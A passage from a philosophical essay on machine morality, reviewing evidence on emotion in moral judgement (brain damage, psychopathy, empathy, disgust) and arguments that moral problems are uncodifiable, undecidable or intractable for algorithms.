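These patients answered the same 50 scenarios as 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral scenarios or the 11 impersonal ones. On eight of the 21 personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act, as did nearly everyone else. The other 13 involved a horrible act that would bring a large benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of endorsing the act in these scenarios were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

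Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules they still knew, such as that one should not harm people and that saving more lives is better. On this account, the rules lead to the ordinary answer unless they conflict, in which case most people's emotions help them decide, and the patients had little emotion to guide them. This explanation fits the pattern well. It also counts against the view that a person must feel something each time they judge, because the patients gave ordinary answers to 19 of the 32 moral scenarios. It counts less strongly against the sentimentalist view that judging requires only a standing tendency to feel, since one patient's loss of guilt was mild and all of them had previously had decades of normal emotional life.

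The result is harder to interpret because the patients and Greene's students were asked different questions. The students said whether an act was "appropriate", but the patients answered questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" People may be unable to face doing something they think is right, or willing to do something they think is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted which action they would choose, but not which action they judged acceptable. So the brain-damaged patients may have differed from other people in what they were willing to do, but less or not at all in what they thought was right.

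The patients also did not simply lack emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which costs them money and looks like anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness does not seem viable. Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested that the damage causes both a loss of concern for others and poor control of frustration when patients are directly provoked. That is plausible, but it makes the patients a poor model of a calm, unfeeling reasoner.

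*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes research in which such patients also judged mainly by results and neglected what the person intended, for example when someone tries to harm another person and fails. It isn't obvious why weaker emotions alone would have this effect. The damage may also make it harder to think about things they can't directly observe, such as another person's plans.

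Damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, produces the opposite pattern. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage show less arousal than usual when they face such dilemmas, and approve more often. Greater arousal therefore seems to accompany more frequent refusal, which supports the idea that emotion influences answers to these dilemmas.

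### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness, impulsive antisocial behaviour, and reduced guilt and empathy. It is probably the nearest human comparison to a reasoner without moral emotions. The comparison is rough because clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that counts criminal history and impulsiveness as well as lack of remorse. A higher total score therefore does not necessarily indicate less guilt or empathy.

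The psychologist James Blair published the most influential early result in 1995, using a task that developmental psychologists had designed for children. Researchers ask children whether it would be all right to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, and then ask the same about pulling someone's hair. Children as young as three tend to say yes to the first and no to the second, which suggests that they distinguish breaking a convention from doing something morally wrong. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction. The usual explanation, set out in *Psychopaths and blame*, is that psychopaths lack empathy with victims and so fail to see that suffering is a reason against an act whatever the authorities say.

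Philosophers who thought that moral judgement requires emotion gave this result a lot of weight, but it was odd from the start. If the empathy explanation were right, one would expect psychopaths to treat hitting people like talking in class, as wrong only because of a rule. Instead, Blair's participants said that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. They may have been unable to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. Or, as men detained in secure hospitals, they may have condemned everything to show how seriously they took the rules.

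Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, had 109 imprisoned offenders sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, in a task designed so that nobody could improve their score by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, which removes most of the reason for thinking that psychopaths cannot tell moral wrongs from other kinds. Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did intelligence, so the study does not rule out that emotional deficits make a difference.

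The trolley dilemmas gave a similar result. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 of them to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. The psychopaths showed emotional deficits on the checklist, and a stressful test did not significantly raise their levels of the stress hormone cortisol, although it did in the other two groups. Yet all three groups were more willing to accept impersonal harms than personal ones, and the differences between the groups' judgements were not statistically significant.

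"Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" concludes that its results "force a rejection" of the strong hypothesis that emotion is causally necessary for judgements of moral dilemmas. That is too confident for a study of 14 psychopaths. In eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved more often on average than the comparison groups, and in four of them the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. A larger study might have found a real difference. The claim that psychopaths don't care also goes beyond the data, because the experimenters measured answers to dilemmas and not how much anyone cared. They inferred the lack of caring from the men's crimes and clinical records. The inference is reasonable, but people commit crimes for many reasons, and the non-psychopathic offenders had committed murders too.

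Pooling studies helps compensate for small samples. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. The paper's own data on offenders showed no link between total psychopathy scores and decisions in dilemmas, but separate components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. This could explain why earlier researchers who relied on total scores got inconsistent results.

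Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others on stories about harm that someone caused by accident, caused on purpose, or tried and failed to cause. The psychopaths differed only on the accidents, which they thought more permissible than the others did. When someone hurts another person by accident, the intention is innocent, so only the harm to the victim counts against the act. Most people seem to let the victim's suffering affect their judgement of the person who caused it, and psychopaths do so less. Many philosophers would say that the psychopaths' answer is the better one, so a lack of emotion may have made their judgement unusual but not mistaken.

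A sentimentalist might say that psychopaths give the right answers only because they know what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can report which foods a religion forbids. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate personal judgement from knowledge of social rules. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits go with differences in both kinds of answer, whereas traits that affected only people's own standards should have been related only to the first. The sentimentalist could still be right, but psychopaths who were merely reporting society's rules would apparently be making small errors about them.

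### Fear, guilt and empathy

Most of these experiments asked about physical harm. Abigail Marsh and Elise Cardinale thought this might explain why the results were so mixed, since a person can condemn physical harm just by knowing the rules. In *Psychopathy and Fear* (2012), they asked volunteers what emotion various statements would cause in another person, and whether it would be acceptable to make them. The statements included threats such as "I could easily hurt you." Volunteers with high psychopathy scores were worse at recognising which statements would frighten someone, and were more inclined to think that frightening people was acceptable. In Cardinale and Marsh's three 2015 studies, psychopathic traits impaired judgements about causing fear but had little effect on judgements about causing physical harm.

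These results are probably the best evidence that an emotional deficit affects moral judgement itself. They fit Véliz's claim that understanding harm depends on having felt it, and the remark of the imprisoned sex offender who had never found fear unpleasant. But part of the problem may simply be a failure to recognise what frightens people. Someone who doesn't realise that a remark will frighten the listener has no reason to condemn it, just as someone who doesn't know a mushroom is poisonous has no reason to condemn serving it. If so, another source of information about what frightens people might correct the problem.

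The evidence on guilt is mostly about action. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, the experimenters multiply it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Chang, Smith, Dufwenberg and Sanfey (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, tested the idea that trustees give money back in order to avoid feeling guilty. In simplified form, their model gives the trustee's utility as

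money kept − θ × (amount the trustee thinks the investor expects − amount returned)

The guilt term applies only when the trustee returns less than the investor expects, and θ (theta) is the trustee's sensitivity to guilt. A trustee with a θ of zero keeps everything. If θ is above 1, the guilt from returning a pound too little outweighs the gain from keeping that pound, so the trustee returns exactly what they think the investor expects.

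Trustees mostly returned an amount close to what they believed the investor expected. When they did so, the scans showed more activity in the insula, a region that other researchers have linked to unpleasant feelings. When they returned less, there was more activity in regions associated with reward. Afterwards the trustees said they would have felt guiltier if they had given back less. This suggests that people anticipate guilt and act to avoid it. They don't need guilt to work out what the investor expects, and they could presumably judge that keeping everything would be unfair without feeling guilty. The model also makes the same prediction for anyone who gives weight to disappointing others, whether or not they feel guilty about it.

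Empathy may not improve moral judgement. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw (1995) told participants about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a charity's help. Participants could move her to the front, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. Of the participants asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

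In a companion experiment, participants decided which of two people would get the pleasanter task. Those who favoured the person they felt empathy for still agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy led them to act against their moral judgement without changing that judgement. In this case at least, a person with less empathy would have found it easier to act on their own standards.

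Paul Bloom made results like this central to *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight that shows us one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark, and we tend to point it at people who are close to us or like us. We know the name and story of the child at the front of the queue, but we know the children behind her only as a number. Bloom would have us rely instead on "rational compassion", a general concern for people's welfare that does not require sharing their feelings.

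The philosopher Jesse Prinz also argues against empathy, but he is a sentimentalist. He points out that people condemn many acts without sharing a victim's feelings, either because there is no particular victim, as with tax evasion, or because they are the victim themselves. He thinks anger, guilt and disgust play the role that others attribute to empathy. So one can accept the whole case against empathy and still believe that moral judgement depends on emotion. Bloom's alternative, compassion, may also be emotional, since people usually experience it as a feeling. He objects specifically to *affective* empathy, and a being with neither that nor any other concern for people's welfare would have no reason to let Sheri or anyone else into the queue.

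### Induced disgust

If emotion causes moral judgement, then inducing an emotion should change the judgement. Psychologists tested this most often with disgust. Wheatley and Haidt reported in 2005 that people hypnotised to feel disgust at an ordinary word condemned wrongdoing more severely when its description contained that word. Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that disgust from other sources, such as a bad smell, also made moral judgements harsher. The results were striking because the disgust had nothing to do with the act being judged. Cima and colleagues cite both studies among the evidence that had persuaded many psychologists that emotion drives moral judgement.

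Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies. They found a very small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a stronger effect than disgusting pictures or stories, so some kinds of disgust might still have had a real effect. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then repeated one of the taste experiments, in which participants drank something bitter, sweet or neutral before judging a set of moral wrongs. The original experiment had found a clear effect with 57 participants, but the replication, with more than 1,100 participants at 11 sites, found no convincing evidence of one.

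This is evidence against the idea that an unrelated feeling can easily change a moral judgement. It matters less to a sentimentalist such as Hume, who thought that disapproval is a response to the act itself, because the experiments deliberately used disgust from other sources, such as a bitter drink. A closer test of Hume's view would weaken people's disapproval of an act and see whether they still judged it wrong, but it is hard to see how an experimenter could do that without also changing people's beliefs about the act.

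### Does less emotion make people more utilitarian?

The results from the brain-damaged patients encouraged the simple inference that people without emotion make utilitarian moral judgements. Several other groups fit this pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports utilitarian judgements in people who have difficulty identifying their own emotions, and mentions similar findings in a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. If the inference were sound, a machine without emotions would tend towards utilitarianism whether or not anyone designed it to.

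Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, gave 208 students sacrificial dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Students who approved more often of killing one person to save others also scored higher on psychopathy, on Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), and on a measure of how meaningless they found life. This seems to support the inference, but it also suggests a problem with the dilemmas: researchers who count every such approval as utilitarian can't tell why a person approved. Someone may approve of pushing one person off a bridge to save five because they care equally about all six lives, or because harming someone doesn't bother them much.

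Quinlan and Cohen mention another reason to doubt the label. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of these dilemmas and thought that only 45% of the impersonal ones and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane and colleagues (2018) used a questionnaire of nine statements to measure two attitudes separately. Some statements concern *instrumental harm*, such as the claim that it is right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. The rest concern *impartial beneficence*, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, however distant they are. One of these says that a person must sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save a stranger's life. A utilitarian philosopher such as Peter Singer would accept both sets of statements, but among ordinary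 people, agreement with one set was only weakly correlated with agreement with the other.

People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept instrumental harm and less inclined to impartial beneficence. People with more empathic concern showed the opposite pattern. So weaker emotions seem to reduce people's resistance to harming someone, but they do not increase concern for strangers and may well reduce it. A psychopath who approves of the push agrees with a utilitarian about that case, but for a different reason, and will probably disagree about giving money to famine relief.

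Answers to dilemmas may also be a poor guide to conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed participants two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. Participants believed that the five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to the one. Only 16% left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read about the same choice. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. Saving five mice from a shock is very different from killing a stranger, but this is one of the few experiments in which participants had to act.

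### The part emotion plays in learning

Nearly all the patients and offenders in these studies had learned their society's morality long before anyone tested them. Emotion might matter most during that learning. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe Blair's later proposal that psychopathy comes mainly from a problem in the amygdala, which the brain needs to associate things with reward and punishment. A child who hits another and sees him cry normally finds the crying unpleasant and comes to feel bad about hitting. A child who isn't troubled by the crying doesn't learn this, or has to learn it some other way.

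Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999 on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and took little account of the future, as people injured in adulthood do. Unlike those people, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems, as though they had never properly learned the rules. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that early damage can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. Two patients are very few, and damage that early could affect many abilities besides emotion. Still, the contrast suggests that an adult may be able to keep making ordinary moral judgements after losing emotions that they needed as a child.

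These findings are hard to extend to machines. The six patients who lost most of their guilt and empathy could draw on what they had learned while they still had both, so their ordinary answers do not show that a mind could manage without these emotions from the start. The two early cases do not show that every mind needs them, either, because a machine might not learn as a child does. A child has to learn morality from a limited number of quarrels, punishments and apologies, and may remember those lessons because they were distressing. A machine might learn from millions of written examples, or by some method that no child could use. To find out whether a machine can reason morally without ever having had human emotions, we would have to study how it works.

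## Arguments that moral problems are too varied for algorithms

On this view, the main obstacle to machine morality is the variety of moral problems, and giving a machine emotions would not remove it. Even a robot carer with real fear, empathy and guilt might treat a frightened patient badly, because no program could cover everything that happens on a ward.

This view has three versions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Moral judgement might be uncodifiable, meaning no finite list of rules could cover every case. Moral questions might be undecidable, meaning no algorithm could answer all of them correctly, however long it ran. Or they might be intractable, meaning an algorithm could answer them but would often take far too long.

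### Rules and their exceptions

Aristotle compared good judgement to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. He thought that laws have to be general, so there will be cases the lawgiver did not foresee, and a decent person then corrects the law. John McDowell took this further in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), arguing that however carefully someone wrote down their idea of virtue as a set of rules, applying the rules mechanically would strike them as wrong in some cases. This need not mean they had changed their mind, because their idea of virtue was never a formula. McDowell thought that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, which he compared to perception.

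Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is that the same feature can count differently in different situations. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you, not merely a weaker one.

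A feature can also count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. Suppose the carer thinks of a joke that would make the patient laugh. Her laughter counts in favour of telling it. But if the joke is about the confused old man in the next bed, who can hear, her laughter would add to his humiliation and so counts against telling it. Someone who believes in rules might propose "cheer patients up, but not at another person's expense". But if the old man is the patient's husband, started the joke himself and loves being teased, the rule needs a further exception.

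Examples like this don't show that the exceptions never end. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out that a principle can mention the context, for instance by counting pleasure in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. The particularist must also argue that no finite list of such conditions would be complete. Philosophers have long tried to write a complete list without agreeing on one, which is some evidence for the claim but not proof.

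A more modest argument is that even with a complete list of rules, someone has to notice when each rule applies. A rule against humiliating people does not settle whether a particular person would feel humiliated, and a second rule about how to apply the first would raise the same problem. Many defenders of principles accept this. Brad Hooker, for example, thinks that right acts are those permitted by the rules with the best consequences, but he also thinks that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and judgement.

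The argument from moral sensitivity is the stronger of the two, and it connects the doubt that algorithms can handle varied moral problems with the doubt that machines can reason morally without emotion. If the carer notices the old man's humiliation because he winces on the man's behalf, a machine without affective empathy would need some other way of noticing it.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argue that autonomous weapons could not act for the right reasons, also use uncodifiability against them. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a commentary on their paper, sets out the objection roughly as follows:

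1. To fight justly, an autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement.
2. Robots follow step-by-step instructions, so a robot could do this only if moral judgement were reducible to an exhaustive list of principles.
3. Moral judgement is not reducible to such a list.
4. So an autonomous weapon could not fight justly.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, rejects the third step, at least for much of morality. He thinks that much of moral and legal life consists of disciplining ourselves to follow rules, which engineers could program a machine to do, and he defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law. But law is not a very good example of rules that can be applied without interpretation. Stenseke (2023) observes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that many legislatures write laws vaguely on purpose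 and rely on judges and lawyers to work out what they mean in new situations. A machine that took over the courts would have to interpret those laws too.

A more basic problem with the second step is that it treats a program's instructions as if they were moral principles. A computer running a neural network follows instructions to multiply numbers, add the results and pass them on. None of these instructions is about civilians or harm. Nobody has written an exhaustive list of principles for telling cats from dogs in photographs either, yet networks learn to do it from examples.

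McDowell's claim concerns rules that someone could apply mechanically without being sensitive to what matters. It does not imply that a finite thing cannot have this sensitivity, since people are finite and some of them have it. One could still call a trained network a code because a finite list of numbers fixes its response to every input, but a human brain may be a code in the same sense, since it has a finite number of cells and connections.

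### Whether learning from examples escapes the problem

A machine that learns from examples can do without a complete list of principles, but it must still extend the examples correctly to new cases. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about this. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both his rule and the teacher's. People rarely diverge like this. On McDowell's reading, this is because we share interests, reactions and a sense of which things are alike, which Wittgenstein called a form of life, and not because each of us has an explicit rule that settles every further step.

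A machine does not grow up in that form of life, so it might agree with us on every example and then judge a new case differently. Suppose engineers train a robot carer on thousands of night shifts in which the staff postponed bad news until a doctor could explain it. One night the patient is a cancer specialist, who calmly asks to see her scan. An experienced carer would probably realise that the usual reason for waiting does not apply. The robot might have learned to wait until someone can explain the result, or it might have learned to wait until morning, since both lessons fit all of its training.

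Machines that learn therefore avoid the argument about lists of rules, but not the argument about new cases. The latter shows only that a machine might go wrong, and people also extrapolate differently from one another. Staff on some wards, for example, would disagree about the specialist's request. A language model also learns from more than a list of labelled decisions. In its training text, a vast number of people explain why one case is like another, complain about rigid rules and change their minds. This text records a human form of life, even if the machine does not share it. Finding out whether that record is enough requires testing how trained models handle unfamiliar cases, because philosophers cannot settle the question from the nature of rules.

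### The halting problem and the drone

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to prove that machines cannot reason morally as people do. He focuses on explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense, that have learned their principles from examples. He frames moral problems as yes-or-no questions about whether an action *x* has a moral property *P*, such as being permissible. He takes from the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene the idea that moral reasoning involves checking a judgement against one's other moral commitments. The machine must therefore answer what he calls a constrained algorithmic moral question, which is whether *x* has *P*, on the condition that *x* is consistent with all of the machine's earlier commitments.

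He then turns to the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to build a contrary program, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's prediction will be false, so no such checker can exist.

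Passamonti applies this to a military drone committed to destroying military targets (especially aircraft), minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone confirms that enemy aircraft are at a base and sets its course to strike. Civilians then gather beside the target, presumably as human shields. The drone has to decide whether to abort, and if its calculations never finish, it will strike. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would predict whether the drone will reach a decision, but he says that Turing's theorem rules out doing this with certainty. The drone might therefore kill the civilians without ever deciding to, and he concludes that no machine of this kind is a moral agent.

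Turing's theorem does not support that conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program stops, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the answer. Passamonti accepts that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, but he thinks we could never know which, because what a machine has learned from examples is inscrutable. But we can know how long a network takes to run without understanding what it has learned. Even if nobody understands what the numbers in a language model represent, its design limits the number of calculations it performs for each piece of text, and its operators can limit the number of pieces.

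Engineers can also put a time limit on any program. The drone's controller could abort the mission unless the moral program approved the strike within two seconds. In Passamonti's story, the drone strikes when the calculation is unfinished because somebody designed it that way. He would say that a drone that aborts by default has not made a decision about the civilians. But an officer who tells her soldiers to hold their fire when in doubt has made a moral decision in advance, and a soldier who follows the order is still a moral agent. The better objection is that some situations have no safe default. If the aircraft were about to bomb a town, more people might die if the drone aborted than if it struck.

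The comparison with people is also unfair. Passamonti asserts that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on, but people freeze, put things off and let events take their course. Sparrow's Adam could not decide what to do about his father until he installed an app. If moral agency required a new decision in every situation and within the time available, nobody would be a moral agent.

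The main difficulty in the drone's situation is moral judgement rather than halting. With two options and three commitments, a program that checked each option against each commitment would stop after six checks. It might well find that neither option passes, because striking would kill civilians and aborting would leave the aircraft intact. The drone would then need a way to weigh one commitment against another.

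Results like Turing's do have a practical consequence for machine ethics. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's, implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour meets a given standard, unless every program meets the standard or none does. A regulator therefore cannot have a universal test for whether software will behave morally, even if everyone agreed on what moral behaviour was. The regulator could still require designs simple enough to verify, or an outer program that enforces limits.

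### Problems that take too long

Passamonti presents his essay as reaching Stenseke's conclusion with less mathematics, but most of Stenseke's results concern intractability, which is a different obstacle. An algorithm can solve an intractable problem, but may take too long to be practical.

Stenseke explains this with a salad bar. If you choose every ingredient that you like on its own, a bar with twice as many ingredients takes you twice as long. But ingredients interact. You may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and hate them together, so to be certain of the best salad you have to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads, and each extra ingredient roughly doubles the number. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second. A mind that could imagine a billion per second would need 13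 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke's figure for the last case is 37 billion years, but that is how long it would take at one salad per second.)

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. By this standard, choosing ingredients one by one is tractable but checking every combination is not. Many important problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. For example, anyone with a calculator can check whether a selection from a long list of numbers adds up to exactly 1,000, but nobody knows a method of finding such a selection that stays fast for every list. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.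 Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, though nobody has proved it.

Calculating the outcomes of combined actions leads to the same explosive growth. Rules can sometimes avoid it. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check whether a plan is permissible under a simple duty-based theory grows only in proportion to the plan's size. In one version of the Golden Rule that he analyses, an agent asks whether it would accept each action being done to it, so it has to compare every action with every one of its own preferences. With ten actions and 20 preferences, that is 200 comparisons. But a judge who followed this rule would never send anyone to prison, because he would not want to go himself. If the agent considers the preferences of 50 other people instead, there are 10,000 comparisons. A computer can make these easily,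 but it is hard to know what those 50 people want and how each action would affect them.

A more ambitious agent might look for rules that would work well if everyone followed them, much as Kant suggested. Game theorists study a related idea, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each person, where nobody would gain by changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and in general so is finding one that comes close. When people can coordinate on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, a computer can find *some* stable arrangement in a tractable number of steps, but finding the best one usually remains NP-hard.

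Researchers have also tried writing duties in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. Most versions that can also describe time, knowledge and action are intractable, meaning that reasoning in them can take impractically long, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question posed in them. Governatori and colleagues produced a tractable version in 2013, but it can express much less.

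Learning moves the work to an earlier stage. Once a system has learned a good response to a kind of situation, it can produce that response almost immediately, as the experienced carer does. Stenseke points out that this speed ignores the cost of acquiring the response, both in the number of examples and in the time spent training on them. A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of how much this can vary. To find a pattern that is wrong in at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of new cases, with a chance of failure no greater than δ (delta), it is enough to have

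(1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

correctly labelled examples, where H is the number of patterns the learner considers and ln is the natural logarithm. The result assumes that the true pattern is one of those H and that the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe every moral case, which gives just over a million kinds of case. If an act is right whenever certain features are present and certain others absent, there are 3²⁰ possible patterns, or about 3.5 billion, but a learner needs only about 500 examples for a 95% chance of being right at least 95% of the time. If any combination of features might have any verdict, regardless of the verdicts on similar combinations, the learner has to see most of the million kinds, because it can't infer anything about the rest from the ones it has seen.

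Particularists think morality has enough pattern for a sensitive person to learn from experience. But the more often a feature switches between counting for and against an action, the more examples a learner needs. Any guarantee that the learner will judge new cases well also no longer holds when those cases come from a different source than the examples, and these are the cases that worry people who think morality can't be codified.

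### Perfect machines and limited people

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", meaning roughly machines that always find the best solution by the standards of their moral theory. This is reasonable, but it excludes much less than it seems to. Intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, usually in the worst case. With only five ingredients there are 31 salads, and a carer deciding what to say to a patient may have only a few sensible options. Many intractable problems also have fast methods that guarantee an answer within a known distance of the best one. When speed matters a great deal, a good decision in time is better than a perfect one too late. Stenseke (2022), an earlier workshop paper, gives examples such as a self-driving vehicle avoiding a collision and a robotic surgeon operating on a patient in critical care.

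One might object that morality never required the best solution, because many acts are permissible without being the best. Stenseke anticipates this and replies that if a machine settles for less, somebody has to decide how much less is acceptable, which will vary from case to case. He is right that this is difficult, and complexity theory cannot be used to answer it. But people already make such decisions when they judge whether a doctor with four minutes to act did well enough.

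Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis is that tractability limits human moral thinking as well, which extends the psychologist Iris van Rooij's proposal about human minds in general. If he is right, people cannot reach their everyday moral judgements by finding exact solutions to large intractable problems, and any psychological theory on which they do must be wrong. It would also be unreasonable to expect anyone to follow a moral theory by a method that no human mind could carry out. The thesis does not specify which shortcuts people use, and Stenseke warns that the formal definition of tractability does not sharply separate feasible problems from infeasible ones.

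Limited minds sometimes behave better than unlimited ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, each will betray in the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first, so they betray in every round. The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

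Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, build a general model of such limits. They describe moral thinking by its breadth (how many individuals and relationships a reasoner considers separately) and its depth (how many steps ahead it follows the consequences). Any finite reasoner, human or artificial, has to give up some of one to get more of the other. A carer can think hard about what one patient will need over the coming weeks, or briefly about everyone on the ward. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are shortcuts suited to different situations, so people with the same values could still disagree because they divided their limited attention differently. However, their model assumes that an ideal reasoner would add up welfare over time, an assumption that particularists and many duty theorists would reject.

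These limits apply to people too, so they cannot explain why a machine would fail at something people can do. Anyone who argues that the limits affect only machines would need to show that human minds can do things no algorithm can. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued this about mathematical insight, but most logicians and philosophers who have examined his argument reject it, and extending it to morality would take further work.

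The limits may still matter to what a machine replicates, because one with more memory and speed than a person would not need the same shortcuts. Kanwal and colleagues warn that a system trained to imitate human judgements may also copy the effects of human limitations. A carer who spends an hour with the frightened patient may forget the eleven others on the ward, and a machine that copied him perfectly would forget them too.

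## How the answer changes under consequentialism

If the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, working out what to do can look like arithmetic. The agent can score each available act with a single formula:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ... + pₙuₙ

Each *p* is the probability of an outcome if the agent performs the act, and each *u* is the sum of that outcome's gains and losses for everyone affected. In the most familiar version of the theory, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility.

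Suppose the carer has a free hour. He can divide it between two lonely patients, which is certain to do each of them 10 units of good, or spend it all with the frightened patient, which has an even chance of doing her 50 units of good and otherwise achieves nothing. Dividing the hour does 10 + 10 = 20 units of good, and staying with the frightened patient does an expected 0.5 × 50 = 25, so he should stay with her. But if success would do her only 40 units of good, the two options tie, and below 40 he should divide his time. They also tie if the probability of success is 0.4, since 0.4 × 50 is also 20. The verdict therefore reverses if the true value of either the benefit or the probability is more than a fifth below his estimate.

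People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about risk. Stenseke points out that an agent could instead choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A carer who did this would divide his hour, because staying with the frightened patient might achieve nothing. The two methods need about the same amount of computing, so a designer has to choose between them on moral grounds.

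### Why the judge might not need emotions

The formula has no term for the feelings of whoever does the calculating. It counts fear and loneliness only when the people affected feel them. Leaving out the decision-maker's feelings could be an advantage. Imagining Sheri Summers's feelings led most of Batson's participants to favour her over other children, which a machine that gave every child's welfare the same weight would not do. The machine would also differ from the patients with prefrontal damage who gave utilitarian answers, because they had lost much of their concern for others, while it would give full weight to everyone's welfare.

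But someone can accept both consequentialism, a theory of what makes acts right, and sentimentalism, a theory of what it is to judge them right. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart did, and in 1973 he defended utilitarianism by appealing to a sentiment of generalised benevolence that he hoped his readers shared. On a view like his, a machine could find the act that a benevolent person would approve of after working through the figures, but finding it would not amount to approving of it. Consequentialism makes it easier to believe that an unfeeling machine could reach the right verdicts, but it does not answer Hume's argument about moral judgment or Véliz's argument about agency.

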